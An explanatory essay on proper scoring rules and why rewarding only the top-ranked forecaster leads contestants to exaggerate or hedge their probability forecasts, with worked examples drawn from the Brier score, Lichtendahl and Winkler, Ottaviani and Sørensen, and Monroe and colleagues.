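# Why rewarding only the top-ranked forecaster distorts probability forecasts

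## Proper scores, and what changes when only rank is rewarded

In a forecasting contest, entrants put probabilities on future events, and whoever scores best once the outcomes are known wins a prize or a title. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, ranks models by how well they predict data the entrants have not seen. Recruiters use Kaggle to hire, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021).

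The usual scores in such contests are proper, which means that a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting exactly the probability she believes. But when a contest rewards only the top rank, entrants want the best chance of finishing first, and a forecast that nobody believes can give them that chance. The same problem can arise with AI systems, because leaderboards now rank them as forecasters and some training methods score a model's answers against one another.

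### Two scores and the property they share

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question is a number between 0 and 1, and a scoring rule turns that number and the eventual outcome into a grade. The obvious rule, which grades forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, can reward them for reporting a probability they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting website, gives the example of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

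Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. His score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it fails, and lower is better. The log score, which goes back to Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It never rises above zero, higher is better, and it drops to minus infinity for anyone who gave the actual outcome no chance at all. (Authors disagree about signs. Some flip the Brier score so that high is good, others flip the log score so that low is good, and nothing of substance hangs on it.)

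Both scores are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these terms using the score a forecaster expects given her own belief. A score is proper if, whatever she believes, she can't expect to do better than by reporting that belief. It is strictly proper if she expects to do worse with any other report.

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Write p for her belief, y for her report and x for the outcome. Her expected score is

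E[(y − x)²] = p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²

= (y − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the report doesn't affect it. The other term, (y − p)², is the expected loss added by reporting y while believing p. It is zero for an honest report and positive for any other.

The penalty for misreporting is also very small near the truth. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring built around a football prediction tournament, notes that an error of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, against a typical score of about 0.25 on an even question. Under a proper score, honesty is best, but not necessarily by much. A forecaster with some other reason to shade her report therefore loses very little by doing so.

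The log score penalizes errors differently, but its expected value is also highest when a forecaster reports what she believes. Metaculus gives an example using a rescaled version in which a report of 50% earns zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects +28 if she reports 80%, +24 if she reports 70%, +21 if she reports 90%, and −34 if she reports 99%. The 99% report earns the most of the four if the event happens, so a single good result is poor evidence of honesty or skill.

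With more than two outcomes, the Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently. MacKay imagines a match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The first does better on the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps over all three outcomes. The second does better on the log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Both scores are proper, but a contest organiser who chooses one is also choosing which kinds of inaccuracy to penalise less.

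### Which changes keep a score proper

Organisers usually rescale raw scores, add them up over many questions, or compare them with a baseline. Some of these changes are harmless. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding something that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. Gneiting and Raftery note that sums are safe as well, so a total over fifty questions is as proper as the score on one of them, provided that the forecaster cares about the expected total.

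The addition rule also covers an amount that depends in any way on the outcome and on everybody else's reports, so long as it does not depend on the forecaster's own report. The amount then has the same expected value whatever she reports, so it cannot favour one report over another. This holds even if her rivals know things that she does not.

Multiplying a proper score distorts it more easily than adding to it does, because the multiplier has to be the same for every outcome. If a miss counts a times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the best report under the Brier score moves from the forecaster's true probability p to ap/(ap + 1 − p). *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows how such a multiplier can arise unnoticed. Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series, and a forecaster receives her reward as soon as the series ends. If Alice wins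 in the second match, the reward comes sooner, so an impatient forecaster gives that case more weight. Suppose each match is a coin toss, so that Alice's true chance of winning the series is 0.75, and the forecaster values a reward after match two 10% more than one after match three. Her best report is then about 0.76. The shift is small, but Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence in data from a real tournament that forecasters change their predictions in response to this incentive.

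The distortion can be far larger. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the rule then used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time from a question's opening to its resolution. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves No. The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting about 74% for those two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by fixing the weights in advance, so if a question resolves early, the remaining days still count as zeros.

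Multiplying a forecaster's score by a factor that depends on rivals' reports causes the same trouble whenever those reports carry information. Witkowski and colleagues give an extreme example in which a forecaster's quadratic score (one minus the Brier score) is multiplied by her rival's reported probability, and she believes the rival always knows the outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the rival will have reported 0, so she scores 0 whatever she reported. Her report affects her score only if the event happens, so she reports 1. Adding the rival's report to her score instead would not have distorted her forecast.

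Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. But they also report Murphy's 1973 result that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

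### Curves, thresholds and ranks

The safe changes all keep the reward a linear function of the score. If the reward is not linear, an honest report is no longer guaranteed to be the forecaster's best choice. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst whose payment is 100 times one minus her Brier score. She believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25, while reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she prefers the certain 75. Her payment is still linear in a proper score, but its value to her is not, so her report moves toward 0.5.

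A threshold makes the reward much more sharply nonlinear, and it can distort forecasts in the opposite direction. MacKay advises anyone paying a weather forecaster to make the bonus proportional to the score and never to trigger it at a cut-off. Suppose a forecaster gets a bonus if her Brier score on tomorrow's rain is 0.04 or less, and she believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.09 at best, so an honest report never earns the bonus. Reporting either 0.8 or 1 earns it if it rains, so by her own estimate either report has a 0.7 chance of earning the bonus.

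Winning a contest also requires passing a threshold, but the rivals' scores set it. Witkowski and colleagues give the simplest case. A forecaster believes that an event has a 0.8 chance, even after taking her only rival's view into account, and she knows that the rival will report 0.9. If she reports 0.8 and the event happens, her Brier score is 0.04 against the rival's 0.01, and she loses. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.64 against 0.81 and wins. She therefore believes that reporting honestly gives her a 0.2 chance of winning the prize.

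Suppose she reports 0.91 instead. If the event happens, she scores 0.0081, just better than the rival's 0.01, and wins the prize. Her chance of winning has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, while her expected score has worsened by (0.91 − 0.8)², or 0.0121, by the formula above. Switching to the log score would not help, because on a single yes-or-no question every strictly proper score ranks first whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability.

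She also has no prize-related reason to stop at 0.91. Every report above 0.9 wins in the same circumstances, so she could report certainty without changing her chance of winning. An organiser who reads the winning entry therefore learns which side of 0.9 she chose, but little about what she thinks.

### Score, relative score and rank

A reward can depend on beating other people without corrupting the forecasts, as the same example shows. The table adds a second kind of reward, the forecaster's score minus her rival's. It assumes that her belief of 0.8 is correct and that the rival still forecasts 0.9, which gives the rival an expected Brier score of 0.17. Lower is better in the two middle columns.

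| Her report | Expected Brier score | Expected score minus rival's | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1600 | −0.0100 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.1625 | −0.0075 | 0.2 |
| 0.91 | 0.1721 | +0.0021 | 0.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.2000 | +0.0300 | 0.8 |

The two middle columns differ by 0.17 in every row. That difference depends only on the rival, so both rewards are best when the forecaster reports 0.80. The last column behaves differently. If she reports 0.91, she expects to score slightly worse than her rival on average but finishes ahead four times out of five.

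An honest report loses by 0.03 when the event happens and wins by 0.17 when it doesn't. A relative score counts the size of these margins, so the rare large win outweighs the frequent small loss, whereas rank depends only on who was ahead.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others, which rewards the better predictors and keeps truth-telling optimal. Witkowski and colleagues later turned the idea into a lottery for a single prize, and some reinforcement learning methods likewise subtract a group's mean reward. Metaculus uses a version called the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. The Peer scores on any question sum to zero, so the system looks as competitive as a ranking,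 but it is still proper. For tournaments, Metaculus then ranks entrants by their summed Peer scores and divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of that sum. It describes this arrangement as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

Relative scores cause problems even when they are proper, because properness covers only what a forecaster should report, not what she should tell other people. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster scored against her rivals does better by keeping her reasoning to herself, because sharing an insight improves the average she has to beat. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told them about commenting less for this reason, especially in tournaments with money at stake. Sempere and Lawsen also note that a forecaster could improve her relative score by entering bad forecasts through puppet accounts, even while her own forecasts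 were honest.

Still, most contest organisers reward rank. One large prize draws more attention than many small payments. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, would have received as much news coverage without its $1,000,000 award. Paying a single winner is also cheaper to administer and sometimes legally simpler.

Players adjust their forecasts to improve their rank even when the stakes are trivial. In 2010, MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go, so he replaced the probabilities he had calculated with much more cautious ones. These turned out to be nearly the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting all along, and he won by 0.002. Players in second or third place have a motive to take more risk instead. After the department switched to the log score,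 some of them assigned 100% to single outcomes near the end and finished on minus infinity.

The worked example held the rival's forecast fixed at 0.9. A rival who also wants to finish first can do the same arithmetic, see that 0.92 beats 0.91 whenever the event happens, and raise their forecast. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model the contest as a game between two such forecasters and find that both typically exaggerate.

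## Theory for a single question: why competitors exaggerate

A contestant rarely knows what her rival will report, so she has to choose her forecast with only a rough idea of his. Lichtendahl and Winkler analyse this situation in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. As Witkowski and colleagues describe the model, two forecasters with noisy private information report on a single event. Each cares about both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other, and one parameter sets the balance between them. The bonus can be a real prize or just the pleasure of being ahead.

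The exaggeration that Lichtendahl and Winkler find is typically a forecaster's best response to an honest rival. It also typically occurs in equilibrium, where both forecasters compete and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Playing against an honest rival

A small example with the same elements illustrates the reasoning. An event starts at even odds. Two forecasters each see some private evidence, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Each forecaster's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both are well calibrated, meaning events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The rival reports his belief honestly.

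Suppose a forecaster's evidence leads her to a probability of 0.7. A small change in her report affects who wins only if her rival's report is very close to hers, so her choice depends on how likely the event is in that case. If he has also arrived at 0.7, from separate evidence, the combined odds are 7:3 times 7:3, or 49:9, which gives the event an 84% chance. The event is therefore more likely in close contests than her own evidence suggests, and she gains by reporting a slightly higher probability than he does. The same argument applies more strongly at 0.75, and again at every step up to 1.

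Write p for her belief and y for her report. If the event happens, she wins when the rival's report is below y, which has probability y² in this example. If it doesn't happen, she wins when his report is above y, which has probability (1 − y)². Her chance of winning is therefore

py² + (1 − p)(1 − y)².

A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability wins 37% of the time if she honestly reports 0.7 and 70% of the time if she reports 1. If she cares only about winning, she reports 1.

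Now let her put weight w on winning and weight 1 − w on her score, taken as one minus the Brier score. Maximising the weighted sum gives her best report as

y = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/(1 − 2w)

for any w below one half, except that the report stops at 0 or 1 when the formula goes past them. Competition stretches her distance from 50%, and the stretch grows with the weight on winning.

| Weight on winning | Report if she believes 0.6 | Report if she believes 0.7 | Report if she believes 0.9 |
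|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any weight on winning, however small, leads her to misreport, because the Brier score barely penalises small misreports. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 worsens her expected score by only 0.0025 but raises her chance of winning from 37% to 41%. The investment writer LeCompte, summarising a February 2007 version of Lichtendahl and Winkler's paper in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, likewise reports that more competitive forecasters exaggerate more.

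The word "typically" in their result matters, though, because competition does not always pull reports toward 0 or 1. In a variation on the example, both forecasters start from a shared estimate of 0.8, and her private evidence lowers hers to 0.6. If the rival has also come down to 0.6, then both have seen discouraging evidence, and the two pieces together put the event at only 0.36. She now gains by reporting a little below 0.6, toward 0.5. Competition pushes her away from the shared starting point, which exaggerates her forecast only when the starting point is on the same side of her belief as 0.5.

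### When everyone competes

A rival who also wants to win will exaggerate too. His reports are then more spread out, so fewer of them fall near hers, and exaggerating a little more raises her chance of winning by less. If both forecasters in the even-odds example put a weight of 0.1 on winning, the equilibrium report for a belief of 0.7 is about 0.74, slightly less than the 0.75 that was best against an honest rival. But a forecaster whose belief is above about 0.87 reports certainty, because many rivals do the same and tying with them is better than narrowly losing to them.

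If both forecasters care only about winning, each reports 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.5 her belief falls. So competition on both sides doesn't restore honest reporting. It also doesn't lead to endless overbidding, since neither forecaster can see the report she would have to beat.

Larger contests push reports to the extremes even when nobody has private information. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasters who all hold the same belief and care only about winning. The paper proves that with enough entrants, equilibrium reports are all 0 or 1, and that the share reporting 1 approaches the event's actual probability as the contest grows.

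Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening. Seven report 1 and three report 0, with ties broken at random. The seven share a 70% chance of winning and the three share a 30% chance, so each forecaster has a 10% chance. Switching from 1 to 0 lowers a forecaster's chance to 7.5%, because she becomes one of four sharing 30%. Switching from 0 to 1 lowers it to 8.75%, because she becomes one of eight sharing 70%. Reporting 0.7 gives her no chance, because someone else will have predicted the outcome with certainty.

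### Overconfidence, and what a reader can undo

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration makes a competitive forecaster look overconfident, along with any decision maker who takes her reports at face value. For example, the forecaster in the table who puts a weight of 0.2 on winning has perfectly calibrated beliefs, but the events she reports at 83% happen 70% of the time, and the events she calls certain happen only about 90% of the time.

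A reader who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the example, the reader inverts the formula by multiplying the report's distance from 50% by 1 − 2w, which turns 83% back into 70%. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who makes the appropriate adjustment can still be well calibrated.

To make that adjustment, he needs to know the weight she puts on winning, which she may not know herself. He also needs to know the shared starting point, because it determines which way she shaded her report. He needs some idea of how much her rivals know and whether they are exaggerating too, and he has to assume that she worked out her best report. If he applies the correction for a weight of 0.2 to an honest forecast of 75%, he wrongly changes it to 65%.

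Even with perfect knowledge, he can't fully recover the forecasters' beliefs from their reports. With a weight of 0.2, every belief from 0.8 to 1 produces a report of 1. He can read that report as 90% and be right on average, but he can't tell the 81% cases from the 99% ones. He loses much more information in a pure contest, because every belief above one half produces a report of 1, which he should read as 75%.

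As a remedy, Lichtendahl and Winkler propose rewarding forecasters through joint scoring rules, which are based on the idea of sharing a business, to encourage them to cooperate. They show that these rules are strictly proper.

### Contests to predict a number

In many contests, forecasters predict a number, such as next year's growth rate, and whoever comes closest wins the prize. Suppose three forecasters know only that the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 minimises expected squared error. If all three report it, each wins with probability one third.

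Suppose one of the three forecasters moves from 0.5 to 0.51. She wins whenever the outcome is above 0.505, which has a 49.5% chance, while her expected squared error rises only from 0.0833 to 0.0834. The two forecasters still at 0.5 have about a 25% chance each. One of them can move to 0.49 and win whenever the outcome is below 0.495, which leaves the last forecaster between the other two with a 1% chance. He does better by moving outside them, but that leaves another forecaster in the middle with a small chance of winning. No set of three fixed reports is stable.

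Hotelling described the same problem in 1929 for competing sellers. Each seller picks a spot along a street, customers buy from the nearest one, and a seller's share of the customers corresponds to a forecaster's chance of winning. With two sellers, both settle in the middle, because one who moved away would get less than half the customers. Two forecasters in the uniform example would likewise both stay at 0.5, so they would still report honestly. With three or more, a forecaster can gain by moving slightly away from 0.5 if the others stay there, and the gain grows with the number of forecasters. With ten forecasters at 0.5, the one who moves to 0.51 raises her chance from 10% to 49.5%.

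Forecasters may exaggerate even when their views differ. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the forecasts cluster around zero and the outcome usually falls far outside the cluster. A forecaster who reports a number just above or just below all the others wins nearly half the time. The paper calls this a Bayesian version of Hotelling's game and notes that honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

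Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, calculate how much forecasters exaggerate when each has private information and the field is very large. All forecasters share a prior estimate of, say, economic growth, and each also receives a private signal. An honest forecast averages the two, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance). In the contest, a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right, and she splits the prize with everyone else who is. Her expected reward is therefore her chance of being right divided by the density of rivals who would also be right.

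Honest rivals put some weight on the shared estimate, so their forecasts crowd around it. At her honest forecast, her chance of being right is at its peak, and a small step in either direction costs her almost nothing. But a step away from the shared estimate immediately reduces the number of people she would have to share with. She therefore puts extra weight on her private signal. When everyone does this, the crowd near the shared estimate thins out until nobody wants to go further. If the signal has precision τ and the shared estimate has precision ν, the honest weight on the signal is τ/(τ + ν), and the equilibrium weight is

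C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

Suppose the shared estimate is 2% growth, a forecaster's signal points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%. In the contest's equilibrium, she puts a weight of 0.618 on her signal instead of 0.5, so she reports about 3.24%. The distortion is proportionally much larger when the signal is weak. If the signal is only a hundredth as precise as the shared estimate, its weight is about 1% in an honest forecast and 9.5% in the contest. If forecasters share no information, honest reporting is an equilibrium because there is no common estimate to move away from.

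Unlike the reports of certainty in the yes-or-no example, these forecasts lose no information. As Ottaviani and Sørensen note, a reader who knows both precisions can work back from 3.24% to the signal of 4%. The model also has a testable implication, which is that forecasts above the shared estimate should be too high on average, so researchers can use a forecast to predict the direction of its error. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two empirical studies that found a strong correlation between forecasts and their errors.

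They also show that exaggeration comes from having to share a prize with everyone who made the same forecast, and that wanting to impress people is not enough to produce it. Suppose there is no contest and the market judges a forecaster's talent from her forecast and the outcome, assuming she reports honestly. If she doesn't know her own talent any better than the market does, she does best to move her forecast toward the shared estimate, because that makes her signal look more accurate than it was. In the growth example she would report 2.5%. The market would eventually recognize this, and in equilibrium her forecasts become vaguer instead of biased.

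### Can strategic forecasts make a better average?

The ten forecasters, who all believed the probability was 0.7, reported seven ones and three zeros. None of those reports is useful alone, but their average is exactly 0.7. An organiser who only wants the average may not mind the distortion in individual forecasts, and may even prefer it.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer argue for this in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013). Their model is again a contest to come closest to an unknown number, in which each forecaster has one signal that everybody sees and one that only she sees. They find that the average of the strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of the honest forecasts the same people would have given. Their 2011 presentation of the work began with the 787 guesses at the weight of an ox that Francis Galton examined in 1906. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds,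 and the ox weighed 1,198. The best guessers won prizes, a detail that people often leave out when they retell the story.

Averaging the forecasts of a large crowd cancels out the errors in their private signals, because those errors are independent. An error in the public signal affects everyone's forecast in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it, however large the crowd is. Honest forecasters all give the public signal the weight that is right for an individual forecast, but that weight is too high when the forecasts are averaged. Competitors give it less weight because they want to stand out.

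Their formulas give a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the shared evidence is worth two past observations of some quantity, each private signal is worth one more, and the task is to predict the next observation. An honest forecaster puts a third of the weight on her private signal, while one trying to win a large contest puts all the weight on it. The squared error of the honest crowd's average forecast is 1.22 times the variance of a single observation. The strategic crowd's error is 18% lower, at 1.00 times the variance, which is the lowest possible because nobody can predict the random variation in the next observation.

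If each private signal is worth more than one observation, the signals are so similar that exaggerating them no longer sets a forecaster apart. She then ignores the public signal and adds random noise to her private one. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as reporting only her latest private observation, which people might do anyway because the latest observation comes to mind most easily.

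Individual forecasts get worse even as their average improves. In the example with one private observation, a single forecaster's squared error rises 50%, from 1.33 to 2.00. Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest contests as a cheap alternative to prediction markets, but they warn that a firm would undermine its own contest if it later punished people for poor individual forecasts. The improvement in the average also depends on having a large crowd. If small groups used the same weights as in the example, the honest average would be more accurate with two or three forecasters, and the strategic average would be more accurate only with five or more.

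Witkowski and colleagues reply that the comparison uses a simple average, and that there are better ways to combine forecasts. The extremized mean averages the probabilities and then pushes the result away from 50%, while the logit aggregator combines the forecasts on a log-odds scale. Both methods can make use of honest reports, and they say both consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

The numerical example supports their reply in principle. Suppose the shared evidence points to 100 and a large honest crowd averages 110. An analyst who knows that private signals got a third of the weight can work out that those signals averaged 130, the same as the strategic crowd's forecasts would have. He gets the same accuracy from honest forecasts, and each forecast is still useful by itself. But he has to know the shared estimate and the weights, or estimate the right adjustment from past questions,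 while a contest organiser only has to average the forecasts. Even if a better aggregator beats the simple average of honest forecasts, it may not beat the simple average of strategic ones, and the comparisons with simple averaging that Witkowski and colleagues cite don't settle whether it does.

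## Theory for many questions: when leaders hedge and when reports stay nearly honest

Real contests usually add up scores over dozens or hundreds of questions, and many people assume that the incentive to misreport fades as the number of questions grows. Sempere (2020) wrote in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that prizes for the top few places distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. This is plausible because luck largely decides a one-question contest but averages out over many questions, while every misreport slightly worsens the expected total score.

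Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this belief folklore. They cite as an example Aldous's remark in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that in the long run it is best to be "honest". This is a little unfair to Aldous, who was talking about expected scores and notes later in the paper that honesty is not the best strategy for someone who only wants to win.

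Earlier theory did not settle whether forecasters report almost honestly when a contest has many questions, as folklore holds. Witkowski and colleagues had an example in which honesty fails for any number of questions and entrants. It did not rule out near-honesty, since a forecaster who exaggerates on three questions out of a hundred is still honest for most purposes. Monroe and colleagues were the first to analyse the usual contest as a game over many questions. They found that the folklore can fail for a forecaster far ahead of the field but roughly holds for two evenly matched forecasters.

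### The spread of a total score

A forecaster's report affects both her expected score and how much her score depends on luck. MacKay gives the formula for the second effect. If an event has probability p and she reports q, the variance of her Brier score is

(2q − 1)²p(1 − p).

A report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so its variance is zero. The variance grows as the report moves toward 0 or 1.

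A weak entrant can use that extra variance. Suppose she faces 32 questions that are toss-ups, and she expects to need a total below 7.5 to win. If she honestly reports 0.5 every time, she scores exactly 8 and can't win. If she picks a side at random on each question and gives it 0.6, her expected total worsens to 8.32, but she has a 5.5% chance of picking the right side at least 21 times, which would bring her total below 7.5.

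A strong entrant wants less variance, because she can lose the prize only through bad luck. Suppose one outcome has a 70% chance on each of 32 questions, and she knows which one. Her only rival doesn't know, reports 0.5 on every question and scores exactly 8. The table gives her expected lead in total score, the standard deviation of that lead, and her chance of finishing ahead.

| Her report for the 70% outcome | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
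|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.56 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 87% |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 97% |
| 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 99% |

Reports of 0.80 and 0.60 are equally far from the true probability, so they have the same expected lead, but the cautious report's lead has a third of the spread and the cautious report wins far more often. It also wins more often than the honest report, even though the honest report has the largest expected lead in the table.

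Monroe and colleagues call this hedging and compare it to the end of a basketball game, when the team that is behind tries more three-point shots and the team that is ahead runs down the clock. MacKay similarly switched to cautious probabilities to protect his lead in the World Cup tournament.

### Equilibria for one question and for two

In the table, the rival always forecasts 0.5. When there is only one question, he has a better option, and that changes what the informed forecaster should do.

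Suppose again that she knows one outcome has a 70% chance, while he thinks the question is a toss-up. If both report honestly, she wins 70% of the time. But he can pick a side at random and report it with certainty. If she stays at 0.7, he wins whenever his side comes true, which is half the time. Her best reply is to report the likelier outcome with certainty too. They then tie when they pick the same side, and she wins 70% of the time when they differ.

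Monroe and colleagues find this equilibrium for two forecasters and one question. If p is the chance of the less likely outcome, the informed forecaster wins with probability 3/4 − p/2 and the uninformed one with probability 1/4 + p/2. In the example, these are 60% and 40%. Both forecasters exaggerate, and the uninformed one gains, since he would have had a 30% chance of winning if both had been honest. With more uninformed rivals, the informed forecaster still reports certainty and the others still pick sides at random.

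Adding a second question makes the equilibrium much more complicated. Suppose the likelier outcome of each question has a 60% chance. The informed forecaster then reports 0.5 on both questions 37.5% of the time. Otherwise she picks one question at random, gives its likelier outcome a probability of 1, and reports 0.5 on the other. Her rival reports 0.5 on both questions 75% of the time, and otherwise chooses 0.25 or 0.75 at random for each.

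She never reports her true belief of 0.6 on both questions. That report would beat a rival who reported 0.5 on both only if both likelier outcomes happened, a 36% chance. Against his equilibrium strategy, it would win about 44% of the time, compared with 56% for the reports she actually uses. Her average report for the likelier outcome is about 0.66, a slight exaggeration. If that outcome's probability were just under two thirds, she would hedge slightly on average instead.

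### A leader who hedges however many questions there are

Monroe and colleagues ask whether a long contest can have an equilibrium in which everybody reports close to the truth, and they construct an example with no such equilibrium. They don't solve for the equilibrium in long contests.

Each question is the toss of a biased coin. Each coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, but the bias is always the same size, say 90 to 10. One forecaster learns which side each coin favours. The others learn nothing, so their honest report is 0.5 on every question. All the forecasters know this setup.

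The proof treats a forecaster's reports on m questions as a point in m-dimensional space. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the list of outcomes is a corner of a cube. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to that corner, so the closest forecaster wins. The uninformed rivals are at the centre of the cube, equally far from every corner.

Call it a surprise when a coin lands on its 10% side. The informed forecaster's score then depends only on the share of surprises, which I'll write as f in the formulas:

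honest report of 0.9: average score 0.01 + 0.8f

halfway report of 0.7: average score 0.09 + 0.4f

rivals' report of 0.5: average score 0.25

The honest report beats the rivals if fewer than 30% of the tosses are surprises, while the halfway report beats them if fewer than 40% are. At 30%, the honest report and the rivals both average 0.25, and the halfway report averages 0.21. So the halfway report wins whenever the honest one would have won, and also in some cases where the honest one would have lost.

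The gap at 30% also means that the halfway report is still at least as good as the near-honest one in every case when the rivals move slightly away from 0.5 and the informed forecaster moves slightly away from 0.9. Monroe and colleagues measure these departures by their root mean square over all the questions. They state that with a true probability of 0.9 and at least 32 questions, moving every report by 0.2 is strictly better than any set of reports within 0.04 of the truth.

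As printed, the general theorem requires more than about 2,300 questions at a probability of 0.9, so it doesn't cover this 32-question example. But a direct count supports the example when the rivals report exactly 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.9 then wins with up to 9 surprises, and one who reports 0.7 wins with up to 12.

So no equilibrium in this setting is close to honest, even with many questions. The band around honesty that the theorem rules out widens slightly as the number of questions grows.

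Hedging gains the leader little when she is already very likely to win. In the 32-question example, it cuts her chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to fewer than 6 in a million, but worsens her average Brier score by 0.04. If she gave even 3% of the weight to her average score and the rest to winning, she would hedge less. Hedging matters more when she knows less. In the earlier table, with 70% coins, it raised her chance of winning from 87% to 97%. But with several hundred questions, she would almost never lose that contest, whether she hedged or not. The folklore is therefore wrong about her best report, but closer to right about how little she gains by misreporting.

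### Why not hedge all the way?

In the earlier table, the best report was 0.51, not the halfway report of 0.60. When rivals stay at exactly 0.5, the closer her report is to 0.5 the better, as long as it stays on the same side of 0.5 as her belief.

But a rival can easily exploit a report that close to 0.5. In the 70% coin example with one rival, he wins 1.4% of the time if he stays at 0.5 while she reports 0.51. If he instead reports 0.44 or 0.56 at random on each question, he wins 24% of the time, because her lead is so small that a little luck can overturn it. The halfway report of 0.60 is much harder to exploit. Against it, a rival who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random raises his chance of winning only from about 3% to about 5%.

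If she reports her honest 0.70, the same gamble lowers his chance of winning from 13% to 8%. Her score already varies a lot, so his best hope is to keep his score at 8 and wait for her to be unlucky. Whether a weak entrant gains by taking more risk can therefore depend on how much the leader hedges.

Monroe and colleagues say that the equilibrium is unknown for more than two questions, even in this simple setting. In numerical experiments with many more questions, they found no way of exaggerating that helped the weak forecaster. They conjecture that exaggeration stops being a good response for him as the number of questions grows.

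### When two forecasters stay nearly honest

The positive result applies to two forecasters who each think the outcome of the contest is uncertain. To see why, suppose that for one question, a forecaster's reports on all the other questions are fixed. Those other questions will leave her ahead or behind by an uncertain amount. Her chance of winning rises with the points she gains on the remaining question, along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

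One question can change the gap between two forecasters by at most one point. If the gap from all the other questions has a standard deviation of several points, one question moves a forecaster along only a short piece of the curve relating her score to her chance of winning. Near the middle of the curve, that piece is almost straight. If it were exactly straight, she would maximise her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which means reporting what she believes.

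The remaining curvature limits how far she might misreport. Suppose the line has slope β and the curve is never more than ε away from it. If she misreports by d, she loses βd² along the line, and the curvature can offset at most 2ε of that loss. She therefore never misreports by more than √(2ε/β).

The theorem needs these conditions:

- On every question, the forecaster is unsure by some minimum amount how her score will compare with her rival's.
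- Her uncertainty about the score differences is smooth, with no spikes at particular values. Uncertainty about the rival's exact reports can supply this.
- The standard deviation of the total score difference is at least 4 points, whatever she reports.
- She thinks that honest reports give her a decent chance of winning, and that no reports would make her a strong favourite. Together with a limit on how lopsided the score differences can be, this keeps her chance between roughly 20% and 80%.

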